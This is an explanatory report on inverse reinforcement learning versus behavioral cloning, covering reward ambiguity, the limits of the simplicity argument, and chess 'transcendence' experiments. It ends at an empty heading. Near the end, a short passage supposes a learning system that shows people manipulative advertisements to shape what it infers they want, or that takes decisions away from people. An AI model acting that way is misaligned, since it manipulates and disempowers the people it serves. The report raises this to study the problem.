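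If the reward is a neural network, the same update works with the network's derivatives in place of the features. Gleave and Toyer point out that the original justification, which relied on matching feature totals, no longer applies, though the method still seems to work well in practice.

A perfect planner requires a different update. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by as wide a margin as possible. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats until the margin is almost zero. Gammelli and colleagues note that if the expert isn't optimal, there may be no weights under which the expert wins, and the algorithm can return zero for every weight. A later method, maximum margin planning, lets the expert lose some of these comparisons with a penalty, so it can still return informative weights.

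### The price of mud

The walker makes only one real choice, at the bus stop, so Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy agree here and the answer doesn't need a loop. The dry path costs 5 and the muddy one costs 3 + m. With β = 1,

P(dry) / P(muddy) = exp(−5) / exp(−(3 + m)) = exp(m − 2)

The recordings put this ratio at 9, so m = 2 + ln 9, or about 4.2.

In m = 2 + ln 9, the 2 offsets the muddy path's shorter length. The ln 9, about 2.2, comes from how consistently the walker chose the dry path, because the planner relates how often a walker chooses a path to how strongly they prefer it. A walker who split their trips evenly would get m = 2, and one who took the dry path 99% of the time would get m = 6.6.

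The precision of the estimate of m depends on the number of walks, n. With 50 walks, 45 of them dry, the standard error is about 0.5. With 5,000 walks and the same share dry, it is about 0.05. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a similar general result for weighted-sum rewards, using a measure that counts errors only to the extent that the demonstrations reveal them.

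Suppose a fence lengthens the dry path to eight steps. The muddy path's total penalty is 3 + 4.2 = 7.2, which is less than the dry path's 8, so a system planning with this reward will take the mud. No demonstration shows the walker making that choice on purpose. The system inferred it from a 90/10 split on a different pair of paths. A cloned policy trained on the same walks would have had no basis for connecting the choice to path length.

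But the conclusion depends on β. If the designer had set β to 0.5, the equation would have been 0.5 × (m − 2) = ln 9, which gives m ≈ 6.4. A lower β assumes a less reliable walker, and a less reliable walker who still avoids the mud nine times out of ten must dislike it more. The muddy path then has a total cost of 9.4, against 8 for the dry path, so the system takes the dry one. Both settings reproduce the recorded walks exactly, so the recordings can't show which is right.

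Fixing the step cost at 1 set the scale of the reward. The demonstrations can't set it, because β and the reward enter the formula only as a product, so halving β and doubling every reward leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. With every reward doubled, a step would cost 2 and the mud 8.4 extra, and the muddy path would still have the lower total cost, 14.4 against 16. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, under Boltzmann rationality, a wrong β doesn't change how the inferred reward ranks policies. Their result requires a reward that can take any form, and it covers only the environment the demonstrations came from. The report later covers what happens when the assumed kind of planner is wrong.

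### Many rewards fit the same behavior

If we no longer fix the step cost, c, we can infer only that β(m − 2c) = ln 9 from the recorded walks, and infinitely many pairs of c and m satisfy this equation. If c = 0, for example, the walker doesn't mind distance and would take the dry path however long it became.

This is the ordinary ambiguity of IRL, and it remains even if the assumed planner is exactly right. (Not knowing how the person errs adds a further ambiguity, which the next section takes up.) It is at its worst with a perfect planner. The demonstrator's policy only has to do at least as well as every alternative:

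θ · f(demonstrator) ≥ θ · f(any other policy)

Setting θ to zero satisfies this for any behavior, because every action is optimal when all rewards are zero. If we model the walker as a noisy planner, we can rule out the all-zero reward, because a walker with no preferences would have split their trips evenly.

Other ambiguities survive under all three planners, and the best known is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each situation, called its potential, and change the reward to

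R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The new reward adds a place's potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure. Over a whole trip, these changes cancel except for the potential of the starting point, provided that the end of the trip has a potential of zero. The total reward for every action available in a situation changes by the same amount, so all three planners behave exactly as before.

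For example, let γ = 1 and give the edge of the mud a potential of 100. The step that arrives there now has a reward of 99, the muddy step has −105.2, and the last step has −1. The total is still −7.2, but someone who saw only the 99 would think the walker strongly preferred to be at the edge of the mud.

Shaping becomes a problem if the system later plans with a different discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the original reward totals −6.5 on the muddy path and −4.1 on the five-step dry path, so the dry path is still better. The shaped reward totals +3.5 on the muddy path, because the bonus for arriving comes one step before the penalty for leaving and is therefore discounted less.

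Changing the dynamics can also expose a difference between rewards that produced the same behavior. For a driver who cares only about time, the ring road's reward is −8 when it is clear and −20 when it is jammed, which averages −11 if the road is clear three-quarters of the time. A reward of −13 when clear and −5 when jammed has the same average, so under either reward the driver prefers the ring road to the bridge, which is worth −12. If the city then fixes the jams, the ring road is worth −8 under the true reward and the driver still takes it, but under the other reward it is worth −13 and the driver switches to the bridge.

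Skalse and Abate show that these ambiguities are harmless as long as the system uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. Data from either of the noisy planners determines how the true reward ranks every possible policy, while data from a perfect planner generally determines only which policies are best. Skalse and Abate also prove that this guarantee fails if the dynamics differ in even one situation or the discount differs at all. Two rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well can then be as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure allows.

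That is a worst case over every possible reward function, including bizarre ones that reward traffic jams. A designer who restricts the reward to a few sensible features excludes most of these, but the protection depends on choosing the features well. This is also in tension with the main argument for IRL, which is that a reward function is supposed to be more useful than a copied policy in new environments.

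### What a second environment can settle

The walker's step cost is easy to estimate with a little more data. Suppose we also have recordings from after the fence went up, when the dry path had eight steps. The log of the ratio P(dry)/P(muddy) is β(m − 2c) before the fence and β(m − 5c) after it, a drop of 3βc.

If the walker now takes the muddy path 69% of the time, the drop is about 3 and βc = 1, so the mud is as bad as about 4.2 extra steps. If the walker still takes the dry path 67% of the time, the drop is about 1.5 and βc = 0.5, so the mud is as bad as about 6.4 extra steps. These are the same two answers that β = 1 and β = 0.5 gave when the step cost was fixed, and the second set of walks distinguishes between them. The overall scale of the rewards remains unknown because it can't be separated from β, but only the ratio of the mud penalty to the step cost matters for choosing a path.

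*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) extends this idea to a learner that can set up any dynamics on a fixed set of situations and actions and watch what the person does. Such a learner can recover the reward as completely as is theoretically possible, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. When the learner has to choose from a limited set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy. Building environments for people to act in is mostly impractical outside a laboratory. Still, the result suggests which demonstrations are worth collecting; for example, a few walks after the fence would add more than another hundred along the same two paths.

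Demonstrators can also differ in how they discount future rewards. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked, necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the reward, up to a constant, from two or more experts who have the same reward but different discounts or environments. It is a strong assumption that two people share a reward.

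*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observes that most earlier work inferred rewards from a single fixed environment and aimed to reproduce good behavior there instead of generalizing to new tasks. Another approach is to ask people to compare outcomes, including ones that never occur in the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer say this can avoid ambiguity about the reward, but it takes more mental effort from the person.

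### Adversarial imitation

If the goal is only to reproduce the demonstrator's behavior, a system can discard the reward after using it to train a policy. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, does this. It practices in the environment, as IRL does, but it produces a policy, as cloning does.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour trace it and maximum causal entropy IRL to the same objective:

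min over rewards r, max over policies π: [total reward of π under r − demonstrator's total reward under r] + αH(π)

For any given reward, the inner part of the optimization finds the policy that beats the demonstrator by the most, counting the entropy bonus. The outer part then looks for the reward that makes this lead as small as possible, which is the reward inferred from the demonstrations.

Ho and Ermon's method replaces the reward with a classifier, a model that learns to tell the demonstrator's situation–action pairs from the policy's. Training alternates between two steps:

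1. The policy acts in the environment, and the classifier trains on its situation–action pairs mixed with the demonstrator's.
2. The policy trains by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for pairs that the classifier takes for the demonstrator's.

In the walker example, a first policy that takes the mud 88% of the time crosses it nearly nine times as often as the walker. Trained on equal numbers of walks from each, the classifier gives a muddy step only about a 10% chance of being the walker's. The policy therefore gets little reward for muddy steps and shifts toward the dry path. When it reaches the walker's 90/10 split, muddy and dry steps both get a 50% chance, and learning stops.

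Practice protects the method against the compounding errors of plain cloning. A kart that has drifted to the edge of the track is in a situation that never occurs in the demonstrator's laps, so the classifier can easily distinguish it from them. The policy gets a low reward there and learns to come back or to avoid drifting, without anyone labeling the situation. The drawback is that the kart has to fall off the track many times during training, which is acceptable in a video game but less so for a real car.

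The final classifier is usually not much use as a reward. If the policy matches the demonstrator, the classifier can't tell them apart better than chance, so it gives the same score to every situation and action they visit. For the walker, that score includes no penalty for mud. When the dry path grows to eight steps, the system can't use the score to plan a new route and would need new demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar therefore list the method under imitation learning, as one without a learned reward. They list a 2017 relative, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, under IRL because it learns one.

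## What each method assumes about the demonstrator

A method can model the demonstrator through assumptions the designer builds in before training or through what the trained system represents afterwards. IRL requires the designer to build in more assumptions, but cloning often produces a system that represents more about the demonstrator.

Suppose the commuter's drive home has 40 junctions with two exits each. A designer who uses IRL might pick two features, minutes and river crossings, and the system learns a weight for each. The designer also supplies everything else needed for prediction, including the map, the traffic and the planner. A designer who uses cloning supplies almost nothing, and the simplest cloned policy stores 40 probabilities, one for each junction. Those probabilities can capture habits that the two features can't express, such as a detour to avoid a former boss's street.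 The IRL system can only treat that detour as an error.

The difference shrinks if the designer replaces the two weights with a large neural network, because the reward can then encode as much about the commuter as a policy can. The designer could even write a reward that encodes exactly the same information as the cloned policy.

### The assumptions side by side

| | Behavioral cloning | Inverse reinforcement learning |
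|---|---|---|
| What the person saw | The recorded situations contain everything she acted on | Same |
| Who the person is | One policy describes all the demonstrators | One reward function and one planner describe them all |
| What the model can express | Some candidate policy matches her behavior | She has a reward function, and the candidates include it |
| How she gets from goals to actions | No assumption | A planner, including her attitude to risk |
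| How reliably she picks the better action | No assumption | A value of β |
| How she weighs later rewards | No assumption | A discount factor γ |
| What she thinks her actions lead to | No assumption | Usually the true environment dynamics |
| Which actions she considered | No assumption | Usually every available action |

Designers who pool data from many demonstrators often treat them as one without noticing. If half the drivers in a data set steer 10 degrees left around a pothole and half steer 10 degrees right, a cloned policy that minimizes squared differences learns the average, 0 degrees, and drives into the hole. A policy that learns a probability for each angle can represent both choices. Pooling causes fewer problems for language models, because the text so far often reveals a good deal about who is writing.

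Pooling demonstrators can also lead IRL to infer the wrong reward. If one commuter always takes the bridge and another always takes the ring road, their combined log is an even split. IRL with a Boltzmann planner fits this log as if it came from one person who values the river at exactly one minute and has no preference between the routes, which is true of neither commuter.

IRL also assumes that the person is pursuing some reward and that the designer's candidate rewards include it. If they don't include it, training still returns a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that, when the candidates are weighted sums of features and there are enough demonstrations, the resulting policy comes close to the best one that any candidate can produce. But even the best one may be far from what the person does. A poor fit to held-out recordings would reveal this, though it wouldn't show whether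 the features or the planner caused it.

The largest assumption is the planner, the model of how a person's preferences turn into behavior. Skalse and Abate say that a complete account of this would settle many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. Most IRL algorithms instead use some simple version of noisy optimality, and most also assume that the person is indifferent to risk. The commuter might care only about time, know the traffic perfectly and still take the 12-minute bridge, because she hates the one evening in four when the ring road takes 20 minutes. This is a third possible explanation of her 48 evenings, besides a love of the river and a wrong idea of the traffic.

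The discount factor can change the inferred reward just as much. Suppose joining the queue for a toll road gives the demonstrator a reward of −5 now and +7 ten steps later, and she never joins. With γ = 1, joining is worth +2, so she must dislike something else about the toll road. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth only about 2.4 when she decides, so joining is worth about −2.6 and these two rewards are enough to explain her behavior.

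A single γ may not describe how a person discounts. Skalse and Abate note that most IRL work assumes a constant discount per step, while a large body of behavioral research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. Someone might prefer $10 today to $15 tomorrow, but prefer $15 in 31 days to $10 in 30. The first choice requires a daily γ below 2/3, and the second requires one above 2/3.

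IRL designers usually assume that the person knows the true dynamics, but the commuter who overestimates the jams doesn't. They also usually assume that she considered every available action. If a tunnel would get her home in 7 minutes, an IRL system with the tunnel on its map will infer that she dislikes tunnels, even though she may never have heard of this one. Cloning needs no assumption about the tunnel, because it doesn't try to explain why she takes the bridge.

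### A reward that is only a policy

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that behavioral cloning is a special case of IRL. Their theorem uses the maximum causal entropy planner, with α as the weight on the entropy bonus. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and turn it into a reward function:

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s)

Under this reward, an action scores better the more likely the policy was to take it. To check what the planner does with it, start at the last step, where the soft value of an action is just its reward:

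V_soft(s) = α log Σ exp(α log π(a | s)/α) = α log Σ π(a | s) = α log 1 = 0

The planner's probability for an action is therefore exp(α log π(a | s)/α), which is π(a | s). The same calculation applies at each earlier step, because the future is worth 0 whatever the person does, so the planner reproduces the policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this kind of reward "myopic", since looking ahead gains nothing.

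The training problems match as well. IRL minimizes the planner's best total, bonus included, minus the demonstrator's total reward. With a myopic reward, the planner's best total is 0, and what remains is

−α Σ log π(a | s)

This is α times the log loss from behavioral cloning. So if the candidate rewards are exactly the myopic versions of the candidate policies, IRL and cloning choose the same policy from the same recordings, however few there are.

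The theorem requires that α is above zero, that the number of steps is fixed, and that the policies' log-probabilities are bounded, so no action can have a probability of zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write β for the weight α, so a larger β in their paper means a less consistent person, the opposite of its meaning in a Boltzmann planner.

For the walker with α = 1, the myopic reward is log 0.9 (about −0.1) for setting off on the dry path and log 0.1 (about −2.3) for setting off on the muddy one. Every later step has a reward of 0, because the walker has no more choices to make. The IRL reward from the previous section gave totals of −5 and −7.2 for the same two paths. The dry path's total is 2.2 higher under either reward, so the planner splits the walks 90/10 in both cases.

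When the fence lengthens the dry path to eight steps, the same planner takes that path only 31% of the time under the IRL reward, but still 90% of the time under the myopic reward. The myopic reward is attached to the choice at the bus stop, so the length of the path doesn't affect it. The recordings were the same in both cases, but the IRL reward adapts because the designer assumed that a walker's reward falls by a fixed amount for each step and a fixed amount for mud.

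### When the rewards can't express every policy

Most designers restrict the reward to a narrower class, such as weighted sums of a few features. IRL is then equivalent to behavioral cloning restricted to the policies that those rewards can produce under the assumed planner. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this equivalence always holds with unlimited data, but with a finite set of recordings it holds only if the environment is deterministic.

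IRL compares outcomes, which depend partly on luck. Suppose both of the commuter's ring-road evenings happened to be clear, so her 50 trips average 11.84 minutes. If minutes are the only feature, IRL looks for a weight on minutes that makes the planner average 11.84 too. The planner expects 11 minutes on the ring road and 12 on the bridge, so it has to take the ring road on 16% of evenings. Restricted cloning looks only at her choices, so it matches the 4% of evenings on which she took the ring road. Because minutes are the only feature, both methods conclude that she enjoys long drives. Over many recordings, the luck averages out. Restricted cloning isn't always better, though, because with chance events its training objective can have several local minima, and a program can get stuck in one that isn't the lowest.

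Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give a rule for choosing between the methods, ignoring how much computation each requires. IRL is preferable if a few weights can describe what the person wants but their policy is hard to write down directly. Cloning is preferable if a few weights can describe the policy but none of the candidate rewards would produce it. When the model is right and there are no chance events, the error in either case is roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of demonstrations. These results are theoretical, and the researchers leave it to later experiments to test how well they apply to practical problems.

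### Any reward fits any behavior

The myopic reward reproduces the commuter's behavior without explaining it. Many other, stranger rewards do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer about someone's goals without assuming anything about how rational they are.

The observer has to split the person's policy into a reward function and a planner, which can be any rule that turns rewards into policies. Everything else about the problem is as easy as possible. The observer knows the environment and the policy perfectly, so more recordings couldn't help, and the person always takes the same action in the same situation.

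Their first theorem is that, for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always output the policy. So the commuter who habitually takes the bridge could hate rivers, as long as her planner outputs that route whatever her reward is.

This is a different ambiguity from potential shaping or an unknown step cost, which observations in other environments can reduce if the planner is known. Here, a new environment needn't help, because a planner can turn any reward into any behavior there too. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is the case can establish what ought to be. In terms of probability, the observer needs

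P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners p. Before calculating how well a reward R explains the policy π, the observer has to decide how plausible each planner is, and the person's behavior doesn't supply that number.

Three of the possible explanations matter most, because they are so easy to construct:

- **The indifferent planner with zero reward.** The commuter wants nothing, and follows a fixed script.
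- **The greedy planner with a reward for doing what she did.** Her reward is 1 for the action she takes in each situation and 0 for any other. The greedy planner picks whatever has the highest reward right now, so she does what she does because she wants to do exactly that.
- **The anti-greedy planner with the opposite reward.** Her reward is −1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other, and her planner always picks the lowest reward available. She hates everything she does.

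All three predict her behavior perfectly in every situation. The greedy pair expresses imitation as a reward. This reward does not depend on minutes, rivers or traffic, and a system that maximizes it does what she would have done. The myopic reward applies the same idea to a person whose choices vary, with the logarithm of a probability in place of the 1 and 0. In both cases the reward function is a copy of the policy, so specifying it takes as much information about the person as specifying the policy.

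### What ignorance about the planner can cost

If the observer can't rule out any reward function, even a cautious policy can lead to large losses. Regret is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy for the same reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever policy a system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

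To see why, take any reward R and its negative, −R. Under R, the system's regret is the best possible total minus its own total. Under −R, the best policy is the one that was worst under R, so the regret is the system's own total minus the worst possible total, both measured by R. The two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst totals, so at least one of them is at least half that difference.

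Suppose a system has to pick the commuter's route, and she either prefers the bridge by 2 or prefers the ring road by 2. If the system always picks the same route, it risks losing the full 2. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average whichever she prefers, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss. This worst case covers every reward consistent with her behavior, including rewards that favor traffic jams. Observers rarely consider all of these equally likely, but her behavior alone can't justify excluding any of them.

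### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often face many explanations for the same data, and usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would rescue the observer. They measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take the shortest program for any planner and reward that together produce the person's behavior.
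2. Add an instruction that applies the planner to the reward. The output is the person's policy.
3. Add an instruction that repackages the policy as one of the three pairs, such as "ignore the reward and follow this policy", with a reward of zero.

Each of the three pairs is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. This depends on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character and every other explanation is very long. But the added instructions are short in any ordinary language.

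Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting the program's running time doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy. Limiting the length of the reward still allows a reward of zero, which is as short as a reward can be, and limiting the length of the planner still allows "pick the highest reward," which is also very short. A designer could require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but a contrived pair can meet that requirement by using one trick in some situations and another in the rest.

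This shows that the strange explanations are almost as short as the shortest one, but not that they are shorter than the reasonable explanation, the one people would give if they understood the commuter well. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the reasonable explanation is longer, partly because it has to include many details about human error. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need the size of that effect for each product and each person.

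They also argue that these details can't all be inferred from the behavior, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a puzzle in decision theory, participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable explanation therefore also contains information about whoever judged what was rational.

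The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Human behavior is complicated, so even the shortest program that produces it must be long, and that program might work by pursuing goals in roughly the way people do. The strange pairs of reward and planner would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, and simplicity would favor the right answer. Physics has a similar problem, since a list of every event in history, together with a law that does nothing, also fits all the data. Physicists don't take this as a reason to give up on simple laws. But a brain may not divide neatly into a reward and a planner, and then its shortest description wouldn't identify either.

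This objection doesn't rule out the anti-greedy trick, which also works on the reasonable explanation. If we reverse the sign of the true reward and have the planner reverse it back before doing what it did before, the new pair produces the same behavior and adds only two minus signs. Which version is shorter may depend on whether the programming language makes it easier to maximize rewards or to minimize costs, so length is a poor basis for deciding whether the commuter loves or hates the river.

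### Assumptions that behavior can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't be inferred from observation alone. For the commuter, one such assumption might be that people rarely prefer a longer trip for its own sake. Another might be that she would want to be told if she had misjudged the traffic. The three standard planners are normative assumptions too, although papers usually present them as modeling choices.

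People constantly make judgments like these about one another, and they often agree. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. They hope that a few such assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data. Some researchers have tried to learn the planner, which also requires assumptions.

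Evidence about what a person is thinking might also help in inferring their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house and can lose only if Bob has the last two tens. The odds favor her, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls, which is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win.

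If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code and see whether she calculated from the cards or from Bob's behavior. If she were human, they would need to know what the signals in her brain represent, which is itself a hard problem. Watching her play other hands would help in practice, but only because observers already assume a lot about how people pursue money and affection.

### What optimizing adds to imitation

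An IRL system can imitate someone without correctly explaining their behavior. Every compatible pair of planner and reward reproduces that behavior, so a mistake in the planner can cancel out a mistake in the reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an exact version of this for the maximum causal entropy planner. They score each policy by its total reward plus an entropy bonus weighted by α. A policy falls short of the planner's score by α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much its probabilities over whole trips differ from the planner's. Only a policy that makes the same trips with the same probabilities matches the planner's score. So if the inferred reward fits the demonstrator perfectly, a system that keeps the same planner and environment will make the demonstrator's trips with the same probabilities, including the bad ones.

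With α = 1, the walker's 90/10 split earns an average reward of −5.22 and a bonus of 0.33, for a score of −4.89. Always taking the dry path earns −5 and no bonus, so it scores 0.11 worse. But if the system drops the bonus and plans for reward alone, as designers often want, always taking the dry path earns 0.22 more than the walker's split.

Whether this is an improvement depends on why the walker sometimes took the muddy path. If those walks were mistakes, the system has corrected them, but if the walker went that way to look at the ducks, the system has taken away something they enjoyed. The inferred reward doesn't include this loss because it has no term for ducks. The designer decided to treat those walks as errors by choosing a noisy planner and a reward with only two features.

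Optimizing harder than the person did can go wrong even with the myopic reward, which is just the log-probability of each choice under the person's policy. Suppose a walker goes left at a fork 60% of the time, and the left-hand route has three more forks where they choose evenly. Each even choice has a reward of log 0.5, or −0.69, so going left totals about −2.6. The right-hand route has no more forks and totals log 0.4, or about −0.9. A planner without an entropy bonus will always go right, even though the walker usually goes left, because the reward penalizes every unpredictable choice. With the bonus, each even choice gains 0.69, which cancels its penalty, and the planner matches the walker's 60/40 split.

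IRL differs from imitation in the same way in a new environment, as the fence example showed. In the original environment, IRL can also do better than plain cloning if it can practice there. It can do better when demonstrations are scarce too, because a restricted reward function leaves less to learn. In both cases, though, the target is still the person's behavior. To do better than the person, a system has to optimize harder than they did or apply their goals somewhere new, and IRL then relies on its assumptions to distinguish their goals from their mistakes.

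The commuter took the bridge on 48 of fifty evenings, and what a system learns from that log depends on what its designer assumes about her. If the designer assumes that she plans well and knows the traffic, her choices imply that she loves the river, and the system takes the bridge on all fifty evenings. If the designer assumes that she cares only about time but overestimates the jams, the system takes the ring road on all fifty. If the designer assumes that she knows the traffic but can't stand the risk of a 20-minute trip, the system takes the bridge until the city fixes the jams, and then switches to the ring road.

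The problem becomes more serious when a system can influence the person it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products, and concludes that they like what they bought. If the assumed planner is always rational, this conclusion is correct by definition, because whatever people choose after seeing the advertisements is what they want. The system can count the purchases as harm only if it assumes that manipulation makes people act against their own goals.

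Getting this assumption right doesn't stop a system from overriding a person's reward function, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as putting the person in a situation where their own behavior serves that reward badly. Anyone who is less than perfectly rational already serves their own reward imperfectly, so a system that considers only the true reward would gain by taking the person's decisions away from them. To prevent this, the reward has to give weight to people making their own choices, which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge their framework doesn't yet capture.

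## What behavioral cloning does with a demonstrator's mistakes

Behavioral cloning does not distinguish mistakes from other recorded actions, so it learns from all of them in the same way. Whether that does harm depends on the mistakes. If the walker takes the muddy path by accident one time in ten, a designer can remove the slips after training by having the policy always choose its most likely action. If the commuter takes the bridge nearly every evening because she overestimates the traffic, the mistake is the most common action in the log, and the same remedy makes it more frequent. If the recordings come from many people of differing skill, the result depends on who acted in which situations, and how often.

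### Slips that scatter

A cloned policy that matches the walker perfectly also takes the mud one time in ten. The usual remedy is to have the policy take the most probable action instead of sampling from the learned probabilities.

Language models have a setting for this called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model draws from the probabilities it learned. At 0.5, it squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which turns the walker's 90/10 split into about 99/1. Close to 0, it almost always takes the most probable action.

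This can work even with a very bad demonstrator, as long as the mistakes are spread out enough that the right action is still more common than any single mistake. Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves and knows the best one, but 80% of the time picks one of the 30 at random. The best move gets a probability of 0.2 + 0.8/30, or about 0.227, and each of the others gets about 0.027. The player chooses a wrong move about 77% of the time, but the best move is still the most probable.

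Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that lowering the temperature can let a clone beat any demonstrator who plays perfectly except for random choices. They also proved that without lowering the temperature, a clone can't beat its best demonstrator if each demonstrator is equally likely to have acted in any given situation. A perfect clone then averages the demonstrators' behavior, so its average reward is the average of theirs. If three people answer 40%, 50% and 60% of questions correctly, their clone answers 50% correctly.

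When the action is a number, such as a steering angle, training removes some of the random error, because a policy that minimizes squared differences from the demonstrated actions learns their average. If the driver's hand wobbles by about 2 degrees around the right angle, the average over 100 passes through the same bend is typically off by 0.2 degrees.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

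Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure skill well. They took about a billion human games played on Lichess, a free chess server, between January and October 2023. For each model, they kept only games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. They trained each model, a 50-million-parameter transformer (the type of network behind language models), to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They never gave the models a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

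Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strength levels, and the results gave it a rating on the Lichess scale. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated no higher than 1000 and 1300 both played at roughly 1450 to 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 scores about 93% against one rated 1000, so the model capped at 1000 was far stronger than anyone it had learned from. The gain disappeared at higher temperatures, as the theory predicts.

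Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate the positions in 100 games by the weakest model to find out where the improvement came from. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%. This fits the way weak players play reasonably for a while and then lose by blundering at a critical moment. If different players make different blunders, the most common move avoids most of them.

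The model capped at 1500 did not get above its cap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data was not varied enough. They think of a player rated 1000 as a noisy version of one rated 1500, but don't think a player rated 1500 is a noisy version of one rated 2000. In positions that came up more than 100 times, the players' choices varied less as the cap rose, but these were mostly openings and endings, because nearly every position in the middle of a game is unique. The result might also be explained by a limit on what a network of this size can learn from game records, since the first two models ended up at about the same strength and the third got no stronger.

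*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of independent errors directly, using simulated experts who wrote about a large set of invented facts about fictional people and places. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. For any given fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

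Zhang and colleagues also found that low temperatures improved several existing language models at answering questions about a given Wikipedia passage. The passage contains the answer, so widespread false beliefs have little chance to affect the model's response. They add that their results concern removing errors and give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

### Mistakes that most people make

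The commuter's cloned policy takes the bridge 96% of the time, and at a low temperature it takes the bridge every evening. If she cares only about time and has misjudged the traffic, the two ring-road evenings that looked like noise were the only good choices in the log, and the designer has removed them from the policy by lowering the temperature.

Lowering the temperature helps when the most common action is better than the average one, but it makes the clone err more often when most demonstrators make the same mistake. If 60% of beginners at chess take a pawn that is a trap, a clone that copies them exactly takes it 60% of the time, and a clone that always picks the most probable move takes it every time.

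The Maia chess models give some idea of how often people's mistakes follow a pattern. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine models to play the moves a person would make. Each learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one band of 100 rating points, from 1100 to 1900. Maia uses the position and the last six moves by each side to predict the move a person is most likely to play. It doesn't search ahead, and adding search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

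The five models reported in detail each matched between 50.8% and 52.9% of the moves in their best rating band. Stockfish, weakened by limiting how far it looks ahead, matched 33% to 41%. Leela, an open-source program that learns by playing itself, reached 46% at most. Every version of Stockfish, including those designed to play badly, matched strong players better than weak ones, so a weak engine makes different mistakes from a weak person.

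McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that every Maia model was almost always better than every Leela model at predicting people's moves, including their blunders, so those blunders can't be purely random. The Maia models still predicted good moves more often than blunders, which suggests that they can predict some human errors but not others. When a Maia model rates an error as the most probable move, it plays that error.

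Each Maia model was usually best at predicting the moves of players slightly stronger than those in its training games. The model trained on players rated 1100, for example, did best on those rated 1200. This could be the averaging effect that Zhang and colleagues studied, if the most common move among weaker players resembles the play of somewhat better ones. A simpler explanation is that better players make more good moves, which are easier to predict.

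Newer models copy human mistakes more closely. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate models with a single one that takes both players' skill levels as input. It predicted moves better than the originals at most levels of move quality, and its advantage was larger for blunders and errors than for the best moves. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) calls its successor, Maia-3, the current best predictor of human moves, with 57.1% matched. This is only roughly comparable with the earlier 52.9%, because the test games may not be the same as in 2020. Reproducing blunders makes a model a more realistic sparring partner, but anyone who wants it to play good chess has a reason to look for better demonstrators.

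A language model can acquire popular falsehoods in the same way. If most of the texts that mention a medical myth repeat it, a model trained to predict the next token learns to repeat it too, and a low temperature makes it do so more reliably. More text of the same kind doesn't help, because the new writers believe the same myth. Abreu and colleagues note that the simulated experts in their experiment erred independently, but real people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions, so a majority vote won't reliably correct them.

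### Skilled and unskilled demonstrators together

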